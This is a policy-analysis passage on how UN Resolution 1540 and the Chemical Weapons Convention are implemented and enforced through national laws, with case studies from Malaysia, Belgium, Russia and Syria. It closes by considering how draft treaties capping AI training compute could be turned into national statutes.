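The resolution does not specify how severely a state must punish violators. The duty to "enforce" the laws implies some penalty, but only the export-control clause expressly mentions penalties, and those may be civil.

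The resolution provides that none of its obligations may conflict with or alter the rights and duties of States Parties to the Convention, or the responsibilities of the OPCW. It does not mention nationals abroad, but a member of the Convention cannot use that omission as an excuse for not covering them.

To follow progress, the Council set up the 1540 Committee, which was made up of the Council's fifteen members and could call on outside experts. The Committee has no right to enter a plant or demand a firm's records. The resolution sets no consequence for a state that fails to pass a law. The Council said only that it would monitor the matter closely and take further decisions if needed.

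### Was the Council entitled to make law?

Governments usually negotiate rules of this kind among themselves, and each then decides whether to join. For Resolution 1540, the United States and Britain discussed the first drafts, then agreed on a text with the other three permanent members before showing it to the ten elected members. More than thirty other governments commented at an open meeting on 22 April, six days before the vote. The Council made a few changes after the meeting.

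India, which was not on the Council, objected that the Council was increasingly legislating for the world. It said the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring them, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" It also feared that this would harm the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. Some governments wanted a treaty that all states could negotiate.

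Their objection had some basis in the Council's past practice. Until 2001 the Council had used Chapter VII only against particular situations or conduct, and even the war crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda were responses to specific events. It issued its first general order after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Resolution 1373 required all states to act against terrorism of every kind. Resolution 1540 was the second, and it addressed a less specific threat, with no comparable recent attack to prompt it.

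The legal dispute is about what counts as a "threat to the peace". Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council determines whether such a threat exists and decides on measures. The article does not require the threat to come from a named country or a single event, and the Council had declared in 1992 that the spread of these weapons was a threat. The wording therefore favours the Council. The objection is that a type of behaviour may never end, so if it counts as a threat, the Council's power to make rules about it may never end either. Spain argued that Resolution 1540 continued what the Council had begun with Resolution 1373, but the Council's earlier use of a power does not prove that it had that power.

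According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, lawyers disagree about whether any court can review the Security Council's decisions, and states have to treat Resolution 1540 as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up the matter.

Supporters also argued that the matter was urgent. Even some critics of the method acknowledged that multilateral treaties can take years, and earlier in 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The strongest argument for the Council's action seems to be that a treaty would have bound only the states that chose to join, perhaps leaving out those that caused the most concern. But the resolution saved only the time needed to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Each parliament still had to pass its own laws, and many have been slow to do so.

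The unanimous vote carries less weight. It shows the text had support beyond the great powers, and Pakistan, an elected member that year, voted for it despite its objections. Still, fifteen governments were making rules for 191 states. Five of the fifteen could veto any later rule they disliked, and India could not. An AI resolution of this kind would meet the same complaint.

Pakistan had a more immediate worry, that states might cite the resolution to justify using force. Chapter VII also allows the Council to authorise force, and the draft referred to combating threats "by all means". The fear was plausible because the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier, citing older Council resolutions as authority. Britain answered that the draft did not authorise enforcement against states, or against non-state actors in another country's territory, and that any such action would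 need a new Council decision. Germany and the United States gave similar assurances.

The resolution's text supports the assurance that any enforcement would need a new Security Council decision. The phrase "all means" appears in the preamble, where it refers to threats from terrorist acts, on the condition that states respect the Charter. None of the numbered paragraphs authorises force. But requiring a new decision lets each permanent member use its veto to protect a friendly government that never passes the required laws.

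Norway expressed a widely shared view when it called non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin". It argued that destroying stockpiles is the best guarantee that weapons do not reach the wrong hands. The resolution mentions disarmament only in its preamble and does not require any government to give up a weapon. The nuclear-armed states had written binding rules for all states on keeping such arms from private groups, but had left their own arsenals to existing treaties.

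The freedom the resolution left to governments probably made it acceptable. They legislate "in accordance with their national procedures" and choose laws that are "appropriate" and "effective". A monist state with a suitable penal code can rely on it, and a country with no chemical industry can keep its controls simple. But such flexible terms make it hard to show that a government has failed. Nobody can count the states that comply with Resolution 1540 in the way the OPCW counts states with all seven initial measures, because the Council never listed the measures that would be enough.

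### How the Committee fills in a matrix

The 1540 Committee keeps a table for each UN member, called the 1540 matrix, with fields for the elements of the resolution. According to the Committee's *1540 Matrices*, its Group of Experts starts with the reports a government has submitted and adds other official information, including what the government has told international organisations. The Committee sends the updated matrix to the government for comment. Once the two agree on the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and, with the state's consent, publishes it on its website.

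Where the Committee uses a code in a field, it has four options:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The Committee considers that the state has taken steps, or the state has cited a specific law or official practice |
| ? | The measures cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant |
| NA | The field does not apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
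| Blank | The Committee has too little information to enter either an X or a question mark |

In a hypothetical matrix for Brenholt's country, the experts can enter an X for possession of chemical weapons, because the government cites an article of its penal code that forbids it. For goods in transit, the government cites an old customs act that deals mainly with smuggled tobacco, so the experts would probably enter a question mark. It has reported nothing about people who finance weapons, so that field stays blank. The country may have no law against such financing, or an official may have forgotten to mention it.

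The Committee warns that an X shows only that there is evidence of a relevant measure, and that the state may not have fully implemented the obligation. The penal code in the example could earn an X even if it never defined a chemical weapon. So a country whose matrix is full of Xs may still have serious gaps in its laws. The OPCW at least tries to distinguish complete measures from partial ones.

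A recorded law also doesn't show that anyone enforces it. The government could cite its ban on possessing chemical weapons and get the X without having trained any customs officers to recognise a suspicious shipment. Asian officials made a similar point about export controls at a forum in Manila in March 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's newsletter, UNODA's *1540er* (2026). They argued that a system can no longer be judged by its licensing procedures and control lists alone, but also by how early officials spot risks and how well the rules work in practice.

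The Committee says that the matrices are meant to help states, not to measure their compliance. This is partly a political bargain, since governments might be less willing to supply information, or to let the Committee publish it, if each blank counted as a violation. The OPCW's questionnaire depends on the same kind of goodwill. But the Committee's approach leaves the Council without an official judgment on whether any particular state has obeyed its order.

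### How much has changed since 2004

Every few years the Committee conducts a comprehensive review of how all states have implemented the resolution. The review that ended in 2016 covered the five years from 25 April 2011 (the 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)*, 2016). To prepare for it, the experts and the Committee reviewed and revised the matrices of all 193 UN members from 2014 to 2016 and sent them to governments for comment (the 1540 Committee's *CR June Consultation Background Paper*).

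The review found modest progress. The number of measures on record had risen by 7 per cent worldwide in five years, according to *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016), a briefing by Security Council Report, a New York organisation that follows the Council's work. In a statement on a United Nations website that year, the Committee's chair called the increase since 2010 steady but slow, and said full implementation would be a long-term task because states' capacities vary. The Council endorsed the review in Resolution 2325. The United Nations (2016) summary describes a rise in legally binding measures but a lack of progress elsewhere.

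The number of recorded measures grew much faster in Africa than in the world as a whole, rising by almost 61 per cent between 2010 and 2015, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *AU to keep building on progress to curb WMD*. If the African and global figures use the same kind of count, and no other region's total fell, African states held at most about 11 per cent of all recorded measures in 2010, though they make up 28 per cent of the UN's members. The increase therefore reflects the low starting count as much as what African parliaments did afterwards.

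Some of the global increase may also reflect better records. Experts who go through 193 matrices will find older laws that nobody had entered, much as the OPCW's count can rise without a new act. The 2016 review is also hard to compare with the next one, because the Committee adopted a new template in 2017 as part of its efforts to reduce the number of fields, and a percentage of fields filled in 2022 would have a different denominator.

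The Committee published its next comprehensive review on 29 November 2022, covering developments since 2016. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2024) says the review recorded progress and called full implementation a long-term task. The Committee's chair had used that phrase in 2016, and another chair used it in August and November 2025, more than 21 years after the resolution was adopted.

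Reporting is the easiest duty to check. The Council called on every state to send a first report within six months, by late October 2004. By August 2025, 185 had done so and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The Committee wrote to the eight in June 2024, met several of them that year and wrote again in September 2025, but the total was still 185 in March 2026. Because the Council only "called upon" states to report, the eight are probably not breaking the resolution by failing to do so. They would be breaking it if they lacked the laws it requires, but that is harder to establish without a report.

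Most governments that report do so infrequently. By August 2025, the Committee had received 539 reports, including first reports and later additions, an average of fewer than three per reporting state in 21 years. Only two states sent additional information between March 2024 and August 2025. For many countries, the matrix therefore has to rely on old reports or on what the experts can find elsewhere.

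Compliance remains uneven even on export controls, one of the resolution's most specific duties. In 2004, the resolution ordered all states to establish them. By March 2026, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, had enacted national export control legislation, according to UNODA. Licensing has spread in the region over the past decade, and the five members without a dedicated law may control some goods under customs or other laws.

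### Offers of help, and few requests

The Committee is better placed to help states than to punish them. A government describes what it needs, such as a lawyer to draft a bill or training for customs staff, and the Committee looks for a state or organisation willing to provide it. By June 2025 the Committee had 33 such requests from 24 states on record. Eleven states had asked for the Committee's own help with writing a report or an action plan.

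Offers of assistance outnumber requests for it. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 46 states and 20 international and regional organisations were offering assistance in November 2025. The Committee had received four matchmaking requests in 2024 and, by that date, five new assistance requests in 2025. The small number of requests does not mean that most governments have what they need. At the Council's meeting in March 2026, several members complained that developing countries in particular have limited access to technical help.

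The mismatch has a few possible explanations. A ministry with nobody who understands export controls may not know what to ask for. Governments can also get help from a neighbour or the OPCW without going through the Committee. Some of the offers may be out of date. In 2024 the Committee invited every UN member and 39 organisations to update theirs, and by August 2025 two states and one organisation had done so. The Committee also revised its procedure in November 2024 to pass requests on faster, but five requests in a year are too few to show whether that worked.

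Much of the help consists of bringing officials together. In April 2026 Costa Rica held a workshop on its national action plan, a voluntary document in which a state sets out which gaps it will close and how. More than forty people from nearly twenty ministries and institutions attended. Even a willing government takes years to comply, partly because the resolution covers customs, hospitals' radioactive sources, laboratories, banks and ports, and one minister rarely controls them all. By November 2025, 39 states had submitted 48 national action plans.

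The Committee also encourages governments to name a point of contact, and 157 had done so by March 2026. It resumed regional training for these officials in 2024 after a four-year break that began with the pandemic. It did not approve its first technical guide, on export controls, until September 2025, 21 years after the resolution was adopted. The guide is not binding, but a drafter in a small ministry can now work from something more specific than the resolution's call for "appropriate effective" controls.

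### A committee that one member can stop

The Council first established the Committee for no more than two years. It has extended the mandate several times, most recently in Resolution 2663 of November 2022, which extends it until the end of November 2032. The long mandate avoids frequent disputes over renewal, but the Committee's members can still block its daily work.

The Committee approves proposals from the Group of Experts only if none of its fifteen members objects, so in practice a single member can stop an expert from attending a workshop. In August 2025 the Committee still had not agreed on a programme for that year, and its members argued about it in public, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*.

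The United States blamed Russia for keeping experts away from events, especially Western-sponsored events and those on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens and chemical weapons investigations. Russia had recently objected to an expert joining a forum on national laws under the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States also accused China of preventing agreement on the 2025 programme by falsely claiming that export controls harm trade. China rejected the charge. It had told the meeting that non-proliferation must not deprive developing countries of technology for peaceful uses. Britain complained of "unwarranted objections" without naming anyone.

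Russia replied that the Committee must keep strictly to its mandate. In its view, control and oversight are not the Committee's functions, and members should not use the resolution as a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs or bring in topics such as information security. This argument has some merit. In 2004 the resolution's sponsors won support partly by promising that it was not about enforcement, and the Committee itself says that its matrices do not measure compliance. But an expert who explains the resolution at a workshop is not inspecting anybody, so the objections to travel seem to go well beyond what the mandate argument can justify. They do the most harm to governments that wanted the advice.

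Both sides raised the subject again in November 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wants it to direct them strictly. The experts took part in 26 events in 2025, down from 32 in 2024. The disputes may not be the only cause, since three of the group's nine posts were vacant in March 2026.

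A separate dispute left the 1540 Committee without a chair in 2026. Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees, mainly because they disagreed over the one on sanctions against Iran. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls this the longest gap in such appointments since the Council first recorded them in 1979. On 19 August, eight months into the deadlock, the ten elected members and the five countries due to join in 2027 protested together (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

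Some work continued. Britain, the usual vice-chair, proposed a programme for February 2026 to January 2027, and this time nobody objected. In March the United States gave the annual briefing in the chair's place, because it held the Council's presidency that month. All Council members, including those that had obstructed one another over the previous year, spoke of the resolution's continuing importance.

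Under its renewed mandate, the Committee must complete its next comprehensive review before December 2027 (United Nations, 2022). It agreed on a method in December 2025 and has begun to update the national matrices, inviting governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. South Korea has asked whether the matrix template, last revised in 2017, is still suitable given advances in science and technology. Changing the template would make the review more relevant but even harder to compare with earlier ones.

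In a full Group of Experts, each member would have about 21 national matrices to update. With six members, each has 32, covering laws on three kinds of weapon in many languages. Unless the Committee fills the vacancies soon, the experts will have little time to look beyond what governments send them.

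## Do missing or weak laws lead to real failures of enforcement?

The OPCW and the 1540 Committee record national laws because they assume that a state without the right laws will be worse at stopping people who help build forbidden weapons. A few well-known cases give a rough test of that assumption. In some, private firms supplied a foreign weapons programme or broke sanctions. In others, investigators or foreign governments have accused the state itself of using chemical weapons.

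### Malaysia had no offence to charge

In the early 2000s A. Q. Khan's network was selling Libya equipment for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The network needed precise metal parts, and one of Khan's associates, the Sri Lankan businessman B. S. A. Tahir, arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a company near Kuala Lumpur, to make them. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found the parts on board.

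Scomi said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, and in February 2004 the Malaysian police accepted that the company had not known their real use. Even with better evidence, a prosecutor would have struggled because of gaps in Malaysian law. Malaysia belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had no comprehensive law requiring a licence to export goods with both civilian and military uses, so sending machined metal parts to a customer in Dubai was ordinary trade.

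The Malaysian authorities held Tahir from May 2004 until 2008 under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. No Malaysian court tried him over the centrifuge parts. The government could still detain him despite the missing export law, but by cruder means. He was held for four years without a chance to answer a charge, and the public never got a judgment on what he and the company had done.

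An export law alone probably would not have stopped the shipments. The network also used suppliers in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa, and those countries' export controls did not stop them in time. In this comparison, the law made its clearest difference after the trade came to light, when German and South African courts convicted members of the network.

Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after Resolution 1540 ordered every state to control exports of weapons-related goods. Such a delay can weaken other countries' controls, because a buyer turned away by one country can try another. Abe (2015), in *Contemporary Challenge of Chemical Non-Proliferation and International Law*, notes that UN inspectors identified 207 companies from 21 states that had helped Iraq build its chemical weapons capability. With that many possible suppliers, a determined buyer can succeed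 even if most countries have strong laws.

### Belgium had the law and used it late

Belgium has all seven initial measures, according to the OPCW. Even so, between May 2014 and December 2016 three Flemish companies took part in 24 shipments of chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without the required export licences. Isopropanol, or rubbing alcohol, attracted the most attention. It is used in disinfectants, paint and varnish, but also to make the nerve agent sarin. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) cites the court summons as saying that 96 tonnes went to Syria and 69 to Lebanon. Other reports put the total at 168 tonnes. The shipments also contained 317 tonnes of three other industrial chemicals.

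The companies had broken the European Union's sanctions on Syria. Since 2013, Regulation 36/2012 had required a licence to export isopropanol there above a certain purity. Like Brenholt's chlorine, isopropanol is on none of the Convention's schedules. A prosecutor bringing a chemical weapons charge would have had to show that somebody meant it for a weapon, and Belgian customs had no sign of that. A customs spokesman said the exports had gone to the same customers for a decade and, as far as customs knew, to the paint industry.

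The sanctions rule made the case possible because it required a licence regardless of what the customer planned to do. The OPCW's list does not cover such rules, so Belgium's entry would have been the same if the companies had committed no offence.

A licensing rule also depends on firms applying for a licence, or on customs noticing when they haven't. The system seems to have worked when someone did apply. In October 2016 the Flemish authorities refused a licence to export €1.93 million worth of other dual-use chemicals to Syria. But customs noticed the missing isopropanol licences only when the goods were already in Syria, according to VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria*.

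Belgium's interior minister, Jan Jambon, told lawmakers that customs may have been duped, because the paperwork falsely indicated that the goods needed no licence (VRT NWS's *How did Belgian companies flout embargo against Syria?*). The companies blamed customs and said that they had not known about the 2013 rule, that the official database of export requirements was out of date, and that customs had checked every shipment to Syria without refusing any.

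The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but both accounts could be true. An officer who knows the rules for a country at war should stop a restricted chemical even if the form contains a false statement. If customs did check every shipment, it had 24 chances to compare the product with the sanctions list.

Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, found in public United Nations trade statistics that Belgium was the only EU member still exporting this class of chemical to Syria after the sanctions began. By the time the story came out in April 2018, customs had investigated and offered one of the companies, AAE Chemie, a settlement. The company did not accept, and the case went to court.

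In February 2019 the criminal court in Antwerp convicted all three companies and two managers. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a short note by a law firm, gives the sentences:

| Company | Business | Fine | Part not suspended | Sentence for a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE Chemie Trading | Chemical wholesaler | €346,443 | €50,000 | Four months, suspended |
| Anex Customs | Administrative services | €500,000 | €100,000 | Twelve months in prison, for one man who managed both Anex and Danmar |
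| Danmar Logistics | Logistics | €75,000 | €50,000 | The same man |

The fines add up to more than €920,000, but the companies had to pay only €200,000 unless they offended again. Anex owed half of the €200,000 but had gone bankrupt in 2017, so the state may never have collected that half. Other freight agents probably noticed the prison term more than the fines. It went to a man whose firms handled paperwork and transport, while the manager of the company that supplied the chemicals got a shorter, suspended sentence.

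The convictions came almost five years after the first shipment and more than two years after the last, too late to recover the chemicals. Still, a court established what had happened and punished those responsible, which Malaysia never did.

Earlier enforcement in Belgium would probably not have changed much in Syria. The trade statistics suggest that Syria received about 1,280 tonnes of isopropanol and a closely related alcohol from 2014 onwards. The 96 tonnes from Belgium would be about 7 per cent of that. More than half came from the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon, which EU sanctions did not bind. The United Arab Emirates reports having all the initial measures and Lebanon only some, but even the full set would not have required either country to copy the EU's licensing rule.

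Some EU exports may also have got to Syria indirectly. Three human rights organisations filed criminal complaints about shipments of isopropanol and another chemical that reached Syria through Switzerland in 2014, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian company targetted in Syrian chemical weapons probe*. They suspected companies in Belgium and Germany of bypassing the sanctions, though a complaint is only an accusation. Customs officials have more difficulty tracking goods that pass through a third country, and the trade statistics may not show where those goods came from.

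### Having an offence and using it

The Belgian case is unusual because it ended in convictions. Eurojust's *Prosecution of sanctions (restrictive measures) violations in national jurisdictions* (2021) comes close to a direct test of whether laws on paper lead to enforcement. The report, from an EU agency that supports prosecutors, compares EU members and four observer states using a 2015 survey updated in 2021. All of them had criminal or administrative penalties for breaking sanctions, but very few violators were held to account.

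All of these states have a law, but hardly any use it much, so among them having a law predicts almost nothing about how often anyone is punished. The survey covers sanctions laws rather than chemical weapons laws, but the same customs officers and prosecutors often handle both.

Lack of practice is one likely reason for failures of enforcement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that many EU members had only limited experience of investigating or prosecuting export control offences (*Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, 2019). A prosecutor who sees one such case in a career has to learn the control lists from scratch, and may prefer a fraud case that is more likely to succeed. The trade has also become harder to follow. Bauer's *WMD-Related Dual-Use Trade Control Offences in the European Union* (2013) describes a growing number of intermediaries,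 front companies and transit points between the seller and the final user.

The European states in that survey are mostly rich and well administered. Elsewhere, the harder step may be adopting controls at all. *Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, 2011) statistically compared how far countries had adopted the export controls that Resolution 1540 requires. It found that a state's capacity to run such controls helped explain whether it had them. This fits the OPCW's explanation for missing laws.

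If capacity explains which countries adopt a law, the law's effect is harder to measure. A country with capable officials is more likely to pass an export control act, and it is also more likely to catch smugglers with or without one. A researcher who found less smuggling in countries with good laws could not be sure that the laws had caused it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, publishes the Peddling Peril Index, which ranks about 200 countries and territories on their controls over strategic trade. Countries earn points for international commitments, legislation, monitoring of trade, action against the financing of weapons programmes, and enforcement. Enforcement carries more points than legislation, so a country with strong laws but little enforcement should rank poorly. Most countries have scored less than half of the available points.

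This is a more useful question than the OPCW's, but the answer is less certain. Anyone can check a statute for a definition, but outsiders can rarely see how well a customs service works, so the index has to rely on public information and indirect signs, weighted by judgment. Nobody can check the scores against the true amount of smuggling either, because successful smuggling goes undetected.

Counting prosecutions instead would be worse, because states without a licensing rule have no licensing offences to record and careful searches find more offences. Belgium is in a list of failures because of its convictions, but some countries may be missing from that list only because nobody there looked for violations.

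### When the government is the suspect

All of these measures depend on the state wanting to stop the crime. The OPCW's table lists Russia as having every initial measure, and Russia updated its information in 2025. Britain holds the Russian state responsible for trying to kill Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. British prosecutors charged two men that year and a third in 2021, and the British government says all three were Russian military intelligence officers. A public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

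Russia denies any involvement. The first two suspects said on Russian television that they had gone to Salisbury to see the cathedral. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not name a culprit, and no court has tried the three men.

If Russia's entry is accurate, its prosecutors could charge a Russian citizen with using a chemical weapon in England. They have not charged the three men, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. If Britain is right, the prosecutors answer to the people who ordered the attack. Even a clause like Britain's on servants of the Crown can be enforced only if prosecutors are free to use it.

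Syria, by contrast, had only a draft law on record in July 2025 and had not updated its information since 2020. Between April 2020 and January 2026, OPCW investigators issued four reports identifying the Syrian armed forces as the perpetrators of chemical attacks, according to OPCW (2026). Assad's government and its ally Russia repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons.

An implementing law probably would not have prevented those attacks. Syria's armed forces carried them out under a government that controlled the police and the courts. A statute would not have given anyone in Assad's Syria the power to arrest a general, though it might have given a later government an offence to charge.

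Two countries are weak evidence, but the longer history of chemical weapons suggests the same thing. By 2014, eight States Parties had declared stockpiles to the OPCW. Six of them (Albania, India, Iraq, Russia, South Korea and the United States), or three quarters, now have laws covering all the initial measures, compared with two thirds of all members. The other two, Libya and Syria, have none. Most of the laws came after the weapons, so these figures cannot show whether a law would have kept a government from acquiring them. They do show that a country with laws covering all the initial measures may still have held chemical weapons in the past.

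A government's own word is not much more reliable. Abe notes that India, Libya and South Korea had all officially said they had no chemical weapons, then declared stockpiles under the Convention. Those weapons came to light because the treaty requires members to declare what they have, and inspectors follow up. But a determined government can still lie in its declaration, as Syria's case shows.

### What changed in Syria after December 2024

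Opposition forces overthrew Assad in December 2024. Within two months the new authorities had accepted the mandate of the OPCW team that identifies the perpetrators of chemical attacks, which Syria had never done before. They have since handed over 37 boxes of documents. Besides the 26 locations that Assad's government declared, the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 its inspectors, with the Syrian authorities' support, found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

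In June the authorities amended Syria's declaration to add weapons and sites that the old government had hidden, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July, although the group notes that 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised about the original declaration remained open.

Syria began to cooperate because its government changed, apparently without passing an implementing law. The number of States Parties with no reported law fell from 27 to 26 between July 2025 and March 2026, and the Marshall Islands, which adopted its law in September 2025, seems to account for that drop.

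The missing law may matter more now than it did under Assad. In January 2026, OPCW inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. The authorities said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, and opened an investigation.

Suppose the investigators find that a guard sold the cylinders. Without an implementing law, they might have to charge him with stealing scrap metal. With a proper law, they could charge him with transferring a chemical weapon, and could also charge a buyer who knew what the cylinders were. The OPCW still considers there to be an acute risk that such material could reach armed groups, and its investigators have already found that one such group, Islamic State, used chemical weapons in Syria. A government that wants to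 prevent this can use offences and licensing powers that would have been useless under the old government.

### What a count of laws predicts

A count of laws is most useful for predicting whether prosecutors will have something to charge once they find a suspect. Malaysia had no offence to charge Tahir with and could only detain him without trial. Belgium did have an offence to charge, but it came from a sanctions regulation that the OPCW does not count. The count therefore has to include the laws prosecutors would actually use. The Eurojust survey also suggests that most offences will go unused unless somebody trains and pays investigators.

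The count is a poorer guide to how many firms will evade the rules. The risk of being caught depends on whether officials notice a missing licence before the shipment leaves, and neither the OPCW's table nor the 1540 matrix measures that. A government could publish better evidence fairly cheaply: how many licences it refused, how many shipments it stopped, and how long it took to discover the ones it missed. These figures are imperfect, since low numbers may mean either that traders complied or that officials missed violations. But a regulator that published them would at least have to explain why it learned of 24 unlicensed shipments only after the goods had left.

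The count predicts almost nothing about violations by governments. National laws leave enforcement to the state, and a state that orders the crime will not prosecute itself. Other countries then have to respond through inspections, sanctions or pressure in the OPCW, and they may not agree. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights, the first time they had done this to any state, but Russia and China voted against it. The vote was 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

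## What would an AI implementing law copied from these models contain?

No treaty yet limits the size of AI models that companies may train, so no parliament has had to write a law enforcing one. But several researchers have drafted or studied such treaties with the Chemical Weapons Convention in mind. Their work gives a fair idea of what national laws would have to contain and how much governments would have to work out for themselves.

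### What the proposals take from the Convention

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. Miotti drew on the Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but left the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks.

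*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international arrangements, including the OPCW, to find lessons for AI. It covers National Authorities and national laws in a single sentence. Its lessons concern inspections, voting power, trade secrets, technical change, rewards for joining, and the reliance on other bodies for enforcement. None is about getting national laws passed, although a third of the Convention's members still lack complete ones.

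Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to end in catastrophe. Their rules on challenge inspections and disputes follow the Convention but set shorter deadlines. For example, a government accused of a breach must explain itself within five days instead of ten. They also cite the 1998 US Act as a precedent for making private industry comply with a treaty, but they do not discuss what the Act contains.

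### The limits and their units

MIRI's draft limits the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, and the size of a group of chips, measured in H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, so the first limit caps the total arithmetic that goes into a model. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that can do about 989 trillion operations a second, so the second limit caps how fast a group of chips can work.

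| Limit | Amount | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored training | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval before starting |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner within the chip limit could break the training ban only very slowly. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The law would therefore rarely affect hobbyists but would affect some universities.

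Small differences in the definition of a FLOP could matter a great deal in court. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored as 32 binary digits. Developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because it is faster, and a lawyer could argue that such a run contains no FLOP under the treaty's definition. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

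The drafts also treat existing models differently. According to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. MIRI's draft lets people keep using these models but bans extensive retraining. Miotti's draft also bans possessing or using them, so a parliament that copied it word for word would make everyone who had downloaded one an offender.

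### From an OPCW-style agency to a council of two

The earlier draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* has the same limits but a different structure. Its agency copies the OPCW's three bodies: a conference in which every member has a vote, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The November version starts with only the United States and China on its council.

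This change affects what other countries' laws would require of their firms. In the book's version, a developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP reports it to the agency and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects or asks for more time. The American rule for new Schedule 1 facilities is similar. In the November version, the developer needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Brazil's parliament, for example, would have to forbid a Brazilian company from training such a model in Brazil without permission from officials of two foreign governments.

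The earlier agency would keep what it learned about lawful runs to itself, whereas the later one would pass everything it receives to both governments. The earlier version would also let a majority of the fifteen approve a challenge inspection. The later version requires both members of its council to agree, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, which no single state can do under the Convention.

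Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China lead the field and will each want to check the other directly, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The two governments may well find this version easier to accept, but it gives every other country's parliament less reason to pass the law. India objected in 2004 when the fifteen members of the Security Council made rules for everyone, and in this version only two countries would make them.

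### What the drafts require of national law

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Must cover people and companies | Must cover banned AI systems | Must cover banned training and research |
| Penalties | Required | Not mentioned | Required only for restricted research |
| National authority | Required | Not mentioned | An agency whose listed duties all concern research |
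| Nationals abroad | Penal law must reach them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reporting of national laws | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deadline for passing laws | None in Article VII | None | None |

MIRI's draft requires each state to pass the statutes it needs to punish restricted research, which includes work on better training methods and more efficient chips. It does not expressly require penalties for exceeding the FLOP limit or hiding a cluster. This omission is strange because those violations are easier to define and measure than restricted research.

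Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a ban without complete penalties, even though the Convention requires both. A treaty that required only a ban would probably leave more states in that position, even though a duty to "prohibit and prevent" something arguably implies a penalty for doing it.

States would not have to tell the agency what laws they had passed either, so nobody could compile a count like the OPCW's or know which countries could not prosecute a developer.

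The November draft does set a deadline for chips, requiring each state to send the agency a register of every cluster above the limit within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. A state can hardly compile that register without the power to make private owners report, and such powers can take far longer to put in place. The United States took 32 months to issue its rules for the chemical industry. Scher and colleagues seem to recognise the difficulty, since they say in an appendix to their draft that they expect states to take until the second year to register the smallest clusters. Miotti's treaty would leave even less time, because it would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it.

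### A model statute

A parliament could fill most of these gaps by adapting chemical weapons law. The table sketches a statute for a country that has joined MIRI's November agreement.

| Part | Chemical source | Clause for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Section 229 of the US criminal code | Knowingly training a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, or attempting it or assisting; a lesser offence for training above 10²² FLOP without approval |
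| Permitted purposes | Article II of the Convention | Only runs that the agency has approved or exempted |
| Declarations | American rules on plants and thresholds | A register of clusters, and notice of each large run before it starts |
| Inspection | Consent, or else a warrant | Access as a condition of a data centre's licence; a warrant for undeclared sites |
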